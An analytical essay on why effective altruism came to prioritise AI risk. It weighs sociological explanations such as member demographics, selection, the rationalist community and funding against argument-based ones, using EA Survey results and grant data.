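# Sociological explanations for effective altruism's focus on AI risk

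## How AI became a leading cause in effective altruism, and what needs explaining

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good, then give away part of their income, choose careers and start organisations accordingly. It began with charity for the world's poorest people. Within about a decade, AI risk (the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe for humanity, up to extinction or permanent loss of control) had become one of its two top-rated causes. Critics attribute the change to who the members were, their social circles and the technology fortunes that paid for the work. Defenders reply that people found the arguments convincing.

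### Oxford, GiveWell and the comparing of causes

In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, likens their approach to arithmetic, working out which causes save the most lives per dollar and giving to those. Crary (2021), in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, a philosopher's attack on the movement, similarly describes the programme as doing the "most good" for each unit of money or time.

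The Oxford group needed someone to calculate how much good charities did per dollar, and GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, had already started. It studies health programmes in poor countries and recommends the most cost-effective ones to donors. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing on famine and affluence inspired many of the movement's early members, defends this record in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). He says donors have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. The movement's usual example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bed nets in sub-Saharan Africa. A hostile Jacobin article, *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), concedes that the foundation is a better place to donate than many of its competitors.

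Members of the movement use the term "cause prioritisation" for choosing between problems such as malaria, factory farming and AI, rather than between charities working on the same problem. The usual criteria are a problem's importance (how many it harms, and how badly), its neglectedness, and its tractability (how much extra money or work would achieve). Neglect counts because the first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the hundredth million. Malaria scores well on importance and tractability, since it killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024 and nets are cheap. But poverty is not itself a criterion, so anyone who could show that another problem scored higher had a case, by the movement's own rules, for directing its money there.

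### The rise of AI, 2015 to 2024

The research group Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, the best record of what members think. Respondents rate how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, from none to "top priority". In 2015, global health and poverty clearly ranked first. That year the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began to fund work on AI safety, when few other philanthropists were thinking about it.

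Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that ratings rose for most causes between 2015 and 2020, then diverged. Ratings for climate change, mental health, nuclear security and research on cause prioritisation fell to their lowest levels in 2024, while those for AI risk and animal welfare rose steadily after each entered the survey. In 2024, about 70% of the roughly 1,850 respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health and poverty. AI risk was slightly more likely than global health and poverty to be a respondent's single top cause. Biosecurity, which covers engineered and natural pandemics, came next at 62%.

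These are averages over whoever chose to answer in a given year, and many of the people who answered in 2024 had probably never heard of the movement in 2015. The averages could therefore have risen whether many people changed their minds or almost nobody did.

Members who work on AI would make roughly this case. AI systems that outperform people at most tasks may arrive within a few years, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that they keep following human instructions and values. A failure could kill everyone alive or permanently end human control over the future. For longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, the loss would also include all the people who might otherwise have lived. Hardly anyone worked on the problem for years, so early funding could achieve a lot. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy,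 describes a field so small that grants went mainly to training people and starting research centres. There is also useful work to do now. The letter argues that more capable AI models have made safety experiments easier to run, and that the field lacks funding and talent. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports more promising projects than people to staff them.

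### Whether AI dominates

Jacobin argues that AI safety has come to "dominate" the movement's organising. That could mean that AI gets the most attention, attracts the most people to work on it, gets the highest ratings from members, or receives the most money. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal.

The claim holds for attention. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but doesn't direct it. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (November 2026), he agreed that AI safety "gets the most emphasis right now", but said it was false to equate the movement with AI safety. Attention from outside is even more concentrated on AI. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), Olvera, a member defending the movement, complains that it paid for bed nets and campaigned for cheap housing but now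 has a reputation for saying that AI will kill us all. Some of this attention has little to do with what members do, so headlines are a poor guide to the movement's priorities. The US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026, and Forlini reads such attacks partly as a way to discredit wider public worry about AI.

Careers are harder to measure. Forlini reports that many members have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety, but gives no count. The firmest figure comes from one training programme, MATS, which takes several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars and reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. This is evidence that the programme is an effective route into the field, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all members choose AI over global health or animal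 welfare, because MATS admits people who already want to work on AI.

Members' ratings show a tie, and so do the answers to a separate question in the 2024 survey, which asked people to divide the movement's resources among broad groups of causes. Ballan gives averages of 35.0% for longtermist causes, 36.6% for near-term human-focused causes and 24.3% for animals. (With 10.0% for everything else, the published figures add up to 105.9%.) The longtermist share covers pandemics and other catastrophes as well as AI. People who are more involved in the movement lean further towards AI, but even among them AI is far from crowding out the other causes.

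The two sides directly contradict each other about money. Robinson told the same reporter that "for many years" global health and development has received "much more money than AI". By Jacobin's count, nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, while about $150 million went to global health and development. Coefficient is the movement's largest grant-maker, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

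The broadest check comes from Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a memo covering more than 70 organisations that evaluate charities or raise money for them. Together they moved about $2 billion in 2025. The split by cause is rough, and Moore had an AI model's help in making it:

| Money moved in 2025 | Global health | Catastrophic risks, including AI | Animal welfare |
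|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations (about $2 billion) | ~50% | ~30% | ~10% |
| Coefficient Giving alone (about $1 billion) | ~35% | ~50% | ~10% |
| All except Coefficient Giving | ~70% | ~10% | ~5% |
| All except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell | ~40% | ~20% | ~10% |

So Robinson was right about the movement as a whole in 2025. Global health received about $1 billion, while all catastrophic risks together received about $600 million, only part of which went to AI. The memo leaves out a few funders that did not report, including one AI safety fund that probably still distributes over $10 million a year, but amounts of that size would not close the gap. The pattern was similar in earlier years. The Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, quotes an outside estimate that AI safety received about 12% of the $2.8 billion Open Philanthropy had given by the end of 2024.

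Jacobin's critic was also right about the largest funder. Coefficient gave more to catastrophic risks than to global health in 2025 by either estimate, though Jacobin's figure of $150 million for global health looks too low. Moore's percentages imply about $350 million. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million for people and farm animals together, which fits Moore's figure better. The difference most likely comes from how grants are credited. Jacobin relied on the *EA Grants Database*, a website that collects grants published by the major funders, and Coefficient makes many of its health grants on GiveWell's recommendation. In *Historical EA funding data*, an earlier attempt to calculate the same totals, Jacco credited such grants to GiveWell to avoid counting them twice. If the database does the same,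 Coefficient's total leaves out much of its health giving.

The comparison also depends on whose money is counted. A commenter on Jacco's figures pointed out that being "an EA funder" is a matter of degree, and that plenty of donors fund evidence-backed health work without any tie to the movement. Many of GiveWell's donors may be like that. The last row of the table excludes both GiveWell and Coefficient, and global health still leads by about two to one.

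Robinson's statement may no longer be true by the end of 2026, though. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Health funding is growing fast too. Coefficient's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an increase from $175 million, and *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) brought the total to $4.5 billion over three years. Not all of this money has been granted yet, however. By the end of November, Coefficient had funded about $373 million of GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and it had committed nearly that much to AI in August alone. GiveWell has other donors, and its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecasts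 total grants near or above $1 billion for the year. The two causes could receive roughly equal funding in 2026.

Explanations need to account for AI's rise within effective altruism, but not for a takeover. AI went from a minority interest to joint first in members' ratings and first in attention, and it drew a growing share of the largest funder's grants. Global poverty stayed near the top of the ratings and kept the larger share of the money, at least through 2025. Animal welfare also climbed in the ratings over the same years, which an explanation based entirely on something peculiar to AI, such as its ties to the technology industry, would not account for.

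### Two kinds of explanation

An argument-based explanation attributes a group's belief to the reasons its members encountered and found convincing. On this account, AI rose because members judged it to be important, neglected and tractable. A sociological explanation points instead to the group's membership, networks, incentives or funding. Sociological accounts of AI's rise rely mainly on four mechanisms.

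Selection changes a group's average view through who joins, stays or leaves, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 20 of a group's 100 members put AI first. If 40 people who already put AI first join, and 20 members who prefer other causes leave, the share who put AI first rises from a fifth to a half (60 of 120).

Peer influence changes minds through trust, admiration or the wish to fit in. Someone who sees that the cleverest people they know worry about AI may conclude that the worry is justified. This can be reasonable, since nobody can check every argument alone, but it also means that a thousand believers may have made far fewer than a thousand independent judgements.

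The self-interest explanation is that people hold a belief because it benefits them. A programmer who thinks AI is the world's most important problem has a moral reason to stay in an interesting and well-paid field. Safety staff at the big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient Giving's letter. Jacobin makes a similar charge against organisations, describing AI safety grants as a way to spread money around a self-selecting community.

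Funding can shift a movement even if everyone in it is sincere and indifferent to money. Grants determine which organisations exist, and so which jobs, fellowships and conferences a newcomer comes across. MATS was some students' side project when Open Philanthropy first gave it a grant, of $250,000, in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. Without a funder that already took AI risk seriously, it might have stayed that small.

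None of this rules out the argument-based account. A student may hear of AI risk only because a grant paid for the reading group, and then accept it because the argument is good. Individual stories seldom show whether the exposure or the argument mattered more. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the movement's New York conference in October 2026, told eNCA of being put off at first when AI became a major cause, and of having been "totally wrong about it". The remark doesn't explain what changed Brandes's mind. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, spent years on global health and doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as colleagues thought, until AI repeatedly progressed faster than Berger expected. Berger attributes the change to that progress, but had also worked for years with colleagues who already took the risk seriously.

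The dispute is therefore over how much the arguments mattered relative to the movement's members and donors. It helps to ask whether AI would still have become a leading cause with the same arguments but different members and donors, and whether it would have with the same members and donors but much weaker arguments.

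## The view that members' backgrounds decided it, and what the surveys show

In the summer of 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference on Google's campus in Mountain View, California. He had written about members who took highly paid jobs so they could donate to health charities. He thought of the movement as mainly about bed nets and farm animals, but most of the conversations at the conference were about AI. In his Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he attributed this to the kind of people who were there.

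### Matthews's explanation

Matthews described the movement as "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers", and thought its ideas increasingly reflected its members' "class position and interests". Matthews admitted the risk of overgeneralising, but wrote that computer science graduates had convinced each other that computer science research was the best way to save the world. Several attendees called global poverty a "rounding error" by comparison. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), Matthews singled out a panel on AI risk as the "most hyped event" of the weekend. The speakers were Elon Musk, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation working on AI risk.

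This explanation combines several ways a background in computing might lead someone to worry about AI. It helps to consider them separately because different evidence is relevant to each.

One possible explanation is familiarity. People who write software for a living have watched programs improve, and may find a claim about future software easier to take seriously than a nurse or a historian would. If so, computer scientists, including those who don't intend to work on AI risk, should rate it higher than other members do.

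Another explanation is that AI risk gives programmers a way to use their skills. They can't do much about malaria except donate, but their training becomes valuable if the world's biggest problem is a technical problem about AI. This would attract people who could do the research, though it gives someone who already has a useful job in global health no reason to switch.

Another explanation is that the belief is flattering. It is more pleasant to think that people like oneself will save the world than that one should send money to the people who will. If this explanation is right, the belief should feel good to hold, at least for those who would do the saving.

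All of these can affect sincere people, and the phrase "convinced each other" also implies peer influence. "Class position" could simply refer to personal risk, since a well-paid Californian is very unlikely to die of malaria but could die in an AI catastrophe.

### The replies in 2015

Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed that the movement could be self-congratulatory and needed more diversity, and they called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of the poor as a rounding error. On AI, they replied that cause prioritisation had always been part of effective altruism, and that people who do it honestly may reach unexpected conclusions. They also said that members focused on AI were a minority. Just before the AI panel, they noted, the conference had heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving to education, development and renewable energy.

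This reply doesn't explain why members turned to AI in particular, since the same principles would also have allowed them to focus on nuclear war or antibiotic resistance.

Ryan Carey, a member who thought AI risk important, went through the article's charges one by one in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), much of which is about arithmetic. Another reply, Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), reproduces the estimate by Bostrom that Matthews had quoted. If humanity spreads to other solar systems and learns to run human minds on computers, the future could hold 10⁵² lives of 100 years each. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being right, the expected number of lives is 10⁵⁰. A donation that cuts the risk of extinction by one part in 10¹⁵ then saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation, far more than any number of bed nets could, while a donation that cuts it by one part in 10⁵⁰ saves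 one. Matthews objected that nobody could tell which of these probabilities was nearer the truth.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet, and by naive expected-value arithmetic you should hand it over, however implausible the promise. Carey pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had invented this as a puzzle, and that MIRI had rejected this way of arguing for its work years earlier. The case for AI work didn't need it either. Matthews had given reasons to be unsure about AI, and someone who is unsure should guess a probability somewhere in the middle, not one in 10¹⁵. Carey borrowed a comparison from Robert Wiblin, a speaker at the conference. Nobody thinks it absurd to campaign in a US presidential election, even though a volunteer's chance of swinging the result is perhaps between one in 100,000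 and one in 10 million.

Carey was probably right about MIRI, but Matthews was reporting what people at the conference said, and an attendee who commented on Carey's post had heard the same thing there. This slightly supports the sociological view, because some attendees were defending AI work with an argument that its inventor considered unsound, so they can't all have been persuaded by careful study of the best case for it.

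Carey responded to the charge of self-interest by complaining that people worried about AI "can't win", because critics call them uninformed if they aren't computer scientists and self-promoting if they are. Carey also described how three prominent people came to the subject. Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI and had to reverse course to work on making it safe. Bostrom came from philosophy. Russell was already a professor of AI when he began to take the danger seriously, during a sabbatical. But Carey chose these examples as a defender, and three prominent people are weak evidence about the few hundred others at a conference.

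At the end of the year, Wiblin (2015) addressed the same charge in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves…*. Going by personal acquaintance, Wiblin reported that the first people to worry had mostly been mathematicians, philosophers and people who worked across several fields, and that computer scientists had, if anything, resisted the idea. (Wiblin was studying genetics and economics at the time.) Almost everyone Wiblin knew who worried about AI had first planned to work on something else, such as poverty or factory farming, and had expected to do a lot of good there. Wiblin wrote that the belief didn't feel heroic either, since in the early days nobody could see a route to a solution. Most of those who were worried thought they weren't qualified to look for one, and many became anxious and despondent.

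If this is accurate, it seriously weakens the flattery explanation and somewhat weakens the other two. A commenter on Wiblin's post argued that, because the money in computing was in ordinary companies, a programmer looking for a convenient morality would do better to believe in earning a high salary and giving some of it away. People who build AI systems would find it uncomfortable to believe that their work might kill everyone.

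But Wiblin was mostly describing the idea's first believers, while Matthews had been describing a crowd. First believers are often unusual people with unusual reasons, and the hundreds who follow may have different ones. By 2015 the idea had famous backers and a popular book, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so holding it was less isolating.

Wiblin also thought the charge would fail even if the facts were as Matthews said. He argued that nobody would find the worry about AI more convincing if it came from chefs and musicians instead of computer scientists, and that a critic who dismisses experts as biased and everyone else as ignorant has ruled out listening to anyone. In his view, the people closest to a technology are usually the first to notice its dangers, as physicists were with nuclear weapons.

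This is a good answer to anyone who treats the members' occupations as a refutation, but it is an incomplete answer to Matthews. The conclusion would be more convincing if computer scientists, doctors and economists with different biases all reached it, and Matthews complained that the movement lacked that variety. Wiblin allowed that other biases could be at work, such as the old human habit of believing that one lives at a turning point in history, but he saw little use in accusing opponents of biases without evidence of how strong those biases are.

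Matthews has since withdrawn much of the criticism. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) writes that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" to dismiss the technology, and that people met at that conference went on to do important work. They included Chris Olah, then working on AI at Google, as well as Amanda Askell, then writing a philosophy PhD, and Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, who both moved to AI safety full-time later. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds the field, but the argument rests on what AI has done since 2015, which readers can check. Matthews retracted a judgement about AI but didn't revisit the claim about why so many members disagreed with it. That claim could still be true, since people can hold a correct belief partly because it suits them.

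### Who the members are

The EA Survey is better evidence of members' backgrounds than anyone's impressions of a conference. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, of whom 68.8% were men and 75% were white. Their average age was 32.4. About 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the top 25 in the world. Nobody knows how closely the respondents resemble the whole movement, because there is no membership list to compare them with. People on the movement's fringes are probably less likely to respond.

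So Matthews was right about sex and race. His description "dominated by tech industry workers" is more doubtful. *Demographics II* (2017), a report on that year's survey, lists computer science as the most common field of study, at 18.9%, followed by maths at 16.1%, philosophy at 9.9%, other sciences at 9.2%, social sciences at 8.6% and economics at 8.4%. Medicine came last at 2.8%. Respondents could choose several subjects, yet the published figures add up to less than 100%, so they are probably shares of all answers rather than of respondents. If so, somewhat more than 18.9% of respondents had studied computer science.

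Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, an analysis of 2,513 members, found a similar pattern two years later. Computer science was again the most common subject, followed by maths, and economics had narrowly overtaken philosophy for third place. A majority of members had studied science, technology, engineering or maths. A conference on Google's premises in Silicon Valley may well have had a higher share of programmers than the movement as a whole.

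There is less data on jobs. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* shows that members who had left education were spread almost evenly across companies, charities, government and think tanks. These categories describe employers, so a programmer at a charity would count as a charity worker. The analysts thought that software engineers were probably over-represented.

In a 2019 survey, Rethink Charity found that people who had worked at effective altruist organisations were demographically similar to other respondents. This is evidence against the idea that the people who run the movement come from a narrower range of backgrounds than its members. The same survey found that AI risk and "meta" work, which includes building up the movement itself, were already the two areas members were most often studying or working on.

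The most direct test of Matthews's explanation would be to ask whether members who studied computer science rate AI higher than members who didn't. The 2019 analysts had the data to do this, but they left field of study out of their main statistical models because they worried that any choice of subjects to include would look like cherry-picking. They included it in a second, exploratory analysis, which looks for answers that tend to occur together. In that analysis, measures of how active a person was in the movement were most closely tied to a high rating for AI. When Rethink Charity removed those measures, the important factors were membership of various groups, involvement and diet. Field of study didn't stand out either time. This is only weak evidence against the familiarity and skills mechanisms, because the analysis captured just 11% to 14% of the variation in answers.

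### Who rates AI highly

Researchers have used four rounds of the survey to study which kinds of members favour AI, or longtermist causes more generally. They changed the questions and methods between rounds, so the results are only roughly comparable.

| Survey | Strongest or most consistent link with support for AI or longtermist causes | Sex, race and age |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Involvement in the movement, including its online forums | Men rated AI higher than women did |
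| 2020 | Engagement | Among more engaged members, men and others rated longtermist causes about equally |
| 2022 | Engagement | Being male, white or younger also predicted a preference for longtermist causes |
| 2024 | Engagement | Men favoured longtermist causes very slightly; race and age made no substantial difference |

In 2019 the largest effects came from members' ties to particular groups. Members of LessWrong, the rationalist community's forum, had 2.5 times the odds of other members of giving AI top priority, with everything else in the model held equal. For those who had come into the movement through 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the odds were 1.9 times as high. However, the models as a whole explained only 2% to 15% of the differences between members, so two members of the same sex, with similar politics and the same forum memberships, could easily disagree about AI. Rethink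 Charity warned against reducing people's priorities to the groups they belong to, and on those figures the warning seems fair.

The 2022 survey, with about 3,000 respondents, is the best evidence for Matthews's view. The researchers took each person's average rating for AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, and subtracted their average rating for global poverty and mental health. Men, white respondents and younger respondents scored higher on this measure, even after the researchers controlled for the other factors, though the effect of race was slight. Engagement with effective altruism mattered more than any of these traits.

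A score of this kind can be high because someone rates AI highly or because they rate poverty low, and much of the difference between men and women seems to come from the second. In 2022, men gave lower ratings to poverty, mental health and animal welfare. In 2020, women and non-binary members rated near-term causes higher than men did at every level of engagement, but among the more engaged there was no gap on longtermist causes. In 2024, women and non-binary members put more weight on climate change and mental health. So men and women differ more over other causes than over AI. Matthews's account, in which men from the technology industry are unusually drawn to AI, suggests the opposite.

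The movement has also become less male, less white and older. The share of respondents who were men fell from 73.8% in 2015 to 68.8% in 2024. The share who were white fell from 88.5% in 2017 to 75%, though the researchers have not always coded race in the same way. The average age rose from 28 to 32. If being young, white and male pushes people towards AI, as the 2022 results suggest, these changes should have lowered AI's ratings over the decade, but the ratings rose. Members' backgrounds may help explain why concern about AI started from a higher level in effective altruism than it would have in another group, but they can't easily explain why it then increased.

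By 2024, engagement was by far the strongest predictor. Members who considered themselves highly or considerably engaged would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term causes that help humans. Less engaged members would give 29.7% and 45.8%. The weaker results for race and age that year don't prove that the 2022 links had disappeared, because the 2024 survey had fewer respondents and the researchers didn't recalculate the 2022 score.

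The link between engagement and AI may come partly from how the survey measures engagement. The top level on its scale means helping to lead a local group, working at an effective altruist organisation or doing something similar, and AI safety offers many such jobs. A doctor who works for a health ministry in Malawi and gives away a fifth of their salary might choose a lower level than a student who organises a reading group on AI. The measure probably doesn't explain the whole link, because members who have signed the Giving What We Can pledge also lean towards longtermist causes, and they can keep that pledge in any job.

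The share of survey respondents who were more engaged also rose, from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022. That alone would raise AI's average rating. But AI's ratings rose among both the more and the less engaged in those years, so the change in who answered doesn't fully explain the increase.

Unlike sex or degree subject, engagement develops after people join the movement, if it develops at all. If it predicts concern about AI better than anything in a member's background does, sociologists have to explain that concern mainly by what happens inside the movement.

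### The beliefs that go with concern about AI

Since 2022 the survey has also included a set of philosophical and practical statements. In 2024, people who rated AI highly tended to agree that effects on the very long-term future matter most when doing good, and that most of the value in the future will come from the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings. They were more inclined to be risk-neutral, meaning they would treat a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives as being as good as saving ten lives for certain. They were also more comfortable with unlikely but high-impact projects, and less willing to defer to mainstream experts.

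These links are moderate, but they are stronger than the links with background. In 2022, people's average agreement with the first four of these ideas had a correlation of 0.55 with their preference for longtermist over near-term causes, which means it accounted for about 30% of the variation (0.55 squared). The 2019 models accounted for 2% to 15%, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because one opinion usually predicts another better than a demographic fact does. Still, members' views about the far future are a better predictor of whether they put AI first than their sex is.

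A defender of the movement can take this as a sign that members care about AI because they accept premises that imply it is important. But background might influence whether people accept those premises, since men and highly engaged members were more likely to hold these ideas in 2022. Perhaps men are on average more comfortable with long shots, and that leads them to care about AI. It's also possible that concern about AI comes first, and someone who picks it up from friends may later adopt the philosophy that justifies it.

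The recent trend fits poorly with explanations that rely heavily on longtermism. Between 2022 and 2024, agreement that the long-term future matters most fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while ratings for AI kept rising. Members were split on the statement in both years. Many evidently rate AI highly without thinking that the far future outweighs everything else.

### Selection or persuasion

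The most engaged members are the keenest on AI either because involvement changes people's minds or because people who don't care about AI are less likely to get involved and more likely to leave.

The share of members who put AI first can rise even if nobody changes their mind, which makes it hard to tell why it rose. Suppose 100 people join, and 30 of them put AI first. Over the next few years, 20 of those 30 stay, along with 20 of the other 70. Half of the 40 who remain put AI first, so the share has risen from 30% to 50%.

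Suppose instead that people leave at the same rate whatever they think, so 12 of the 30 and 28 of the 70 stay. Eight of the 28 are then persuaded to put AI first. Again, 40 people remain and 20 of them put AI first.

In both cases, a single survey at that point would find that half of the established members put AI first, against 30% of newcomers. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to follow the same people for several years, including those who leave, or at least ask those who stay what they used to think. None of the 40 would report a change in the first case, while eight would in the second.

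In the 2019 survey, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered a question like this said that they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had prioritised when they first got involved. Of those who had switched, 57% had moved away from global poverty and the next largest group, 11%, from climate change. When they had to choose one broad cause, slightly more than half of the switchers chose the long-term future, a category that covers AI along with other existential risks. That is roughly 430 people, or more than a fifth of everyone who answered. Few people had switched to global poverty, and 84% of those who chose it had never prioritised anything else.

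Rethink Charity found that 55% of the members who chose the long-term future had started out with a different priority. Selection therefore can't be the whole explanation. The result also gives some support to Wiblin, though 55% is not "almost everyone". It is also a problem for the idea that people came to AI to feel useful, since many of them had already found a cause they thought worth working on. However, the survey relied on people's recollections of their own past views, and people tend to remember such changes as neater than they were.

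There is also evidence that people join effective altruism or lose interest in it partly because of its causes, so being known for AI will attract some people and put off others. In 2019, disagreement over causes was the second most common reason members gave for a decline in their interest over the previous year. In a smaller survey in the winter of 2023–24, almost a third of respondents thought they probably would not have got involved if the movement had not been significantly engaged with the causes they cared about at the time.

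Who leaves doesn't seem to depend on the traits Matthews pointed to. If the focus on AI were driving women away, they should be dropping out faster than men. *EA Survey 2022* compared people who joined in the same year across successive surveys and found no evidence of a significant difference. The evidence on age is less clear. Rethink Priorities suspected in 2020 that older members were more likely to leave, perhaps because almost everyone else was young. Older members rate longtermist causes lower, so their departure would shift the average towards AI.

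An analysis of the 2020 data compared people who had joined in the same year and found that the more engaged were still more longtermist. Among people with the same level of engagement, the number of years they had spent in the movement made little difference, so people don't come to worry about AI simply by staying long enough. The exception was the most engaged group, where those who had been in longest were noticeably less interested in near-term causes. That would fit with supporters of near-term causes leaving over time, and also with long-serving members changing their minds.

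Even a perfect record of who changed their mind would not show why. Highly engaged members were more likely to have switched causes than less engaged ones, but they had probably both heard more of the arguments and spent more time with other effective altruists.

### What a uniform group can't show

Testing Matthews's view on the movement's own surveys has a further problem. To measure the effect of something, researchers need to compare people who have it with people who don't. A doctor couldn't learn whether thin air causes headaches by studying only a village where everyone lives at the same altitude. The headaches would vary from person to person for other reasons, and altitude would explain none of the variation even if it caused most of the headaches.

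Effective altruists are alike in several respects. Rethink Charity found in 2019 that 94% had a degree or were studying for one, about 86% were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, and 80.7% identified with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. If being a secular, highly educated consequentialist is what makes a person receptive to the case for AI risk, then background would matter a great deal, but the surveys would barely detect its effect because most members share that background. The low explanatory power of the 2019 models is what one would expect in that case.

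The same caution applies to sex and race, which vary more among members. The women who join are not a random sample of women. Like the men, they found the movement's style of reasoning appealing, and after joining they hear the same talks and have the same conversations. They rate AI about as highly as the men do, which shows that sex makes little difference among people who have already joined. A movement that had developed among nurses or aid workers might have had different priorities, shared by its men and women.

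The 2024 data contain weak evidence of this. The analysts first thought that living outside the United States affected how people rated AI risk, climate change and mental health, but the effect probably came from a few countries, including India and the Philippines, whose respondents differed a lot from the general trend. Americans rated these causes much as people in most other countries did. The analysts dropped country from their models because splitting respondents into Americans and everyone else was misleading.

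## The view that the rationalist community brought the cause with it

In the 2019 survey, members of the forum LessWrong were much more likely than other effective altruists to give AI top priority. One explanation is that a group of people had been worrying about AI for about a decade before effective altruism had a name, and many of them joined the new movement and brought the worry with them. On this view, effective altruists adopted the cause from this group before comparing it with other causes.

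### The older network

Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to build advanced AI, and its aim later became making such AI safe. It was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI act according to human values, to Yudkowsky's work. Many of today's best-known researchers credit his writing, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field.

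In a 2003 paper, Bostrom described an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The institute sponsored Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning. The blog started in 2006, and its main writers were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, where readers could publish their own posts. The people who gathered there became known as the rationalist community. They wanted to reason better about everything, and they discussed AI from the start.

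Giving What We Can began that year in the same city as Bostrom's institute, and the two circles soon overlapped. Toby Ord later worked for Bostrom, and the Centre for Effective Altruism shared offices with the institute for years. The *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), long the centre's legal home, lists the charity's affiliations with Bostrom's institute and with the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford research group. The charity still shared an office with the latter and had at times given grants to such groups. In America, Luke Muehlhauser ran Yudkowsky's institute before becoming a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy. In 2012, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky rejected that institute's case for donations in a post on LessWrong. The movement's own online forum runs on LessWrong's software.

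Venkatesh Rao, an independent blogger, has watched the rationalists for nearly 20 years. Rao's blog started at about the same time as Overcoming Bias and shared many of its readers, and Rao is friends with a number of insiders but doesn't share their basic ideas. *EA Safety* (Rao 2026) describes how the rationalists grew from one blog into a "powerhouse institutional landscape" that is shaping the future of AI. The essay groups effective altruism with rationalism, longtermism, existential risk research, AI safety and parts of the AI industry as the "EA formation". Rao thinks its members are good at doubting claims within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. They will happily debate whether to be 60% or 80% confident of something, but seldom ask whether another discipline or moral tradition includes something that their framework can't represent at all.

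If Rao is right, the rationalists passed on a way of thinking as well as a topic. People who are used to multiplying small probabilities by enormous stakes will find the case for AI risk easy to follow, and the 2024 survey did find that members who rate AI highly are more comfortable with long shots. But Rao also calls the style "low-empiricism", which is a strange description of a movement that grew up around GiveWell's reviews of health trials. The inheritance claim is also hard to test. To know whether the belief spread from rationalists to other people, we have to be able to tell them apart, and Rao's grouping makes that hard. It includes anyone shaped by these ideas, so a malaria researcher who is convinced by the argument about AI may count as part of the group for that reason alone.

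### How many members came through LessWrong

In the first EA Survey, in 2014, 39.1% of respondents said they had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, more than through any other source, and 44.1% said LessWrong had been important in getting them involved.

These figures may be too high for the movement as a whole, because people who find a survey through a website are likely to be fans of that website. Excluding respondents who reached the 2024 survey through 80,000 Hours reduced the share who first heard of the movement there from 15.8% to 11.5%. Something similar could have happened with LessWrong in 2014, but even half of 39.1% would be a lot for one forum.

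The same respondents chose poverty as their favourite cause, followed by building up the movement and promoting rationality, both ahead of AI. Yudkowsky's institute was the fourth-largest recipient of their donations, so some were already funding work on AI risk. But AI was not yet a leading cause, even though the movement had been in contact with rationalists for five years and had recruited its members largely through a rationalist forum.

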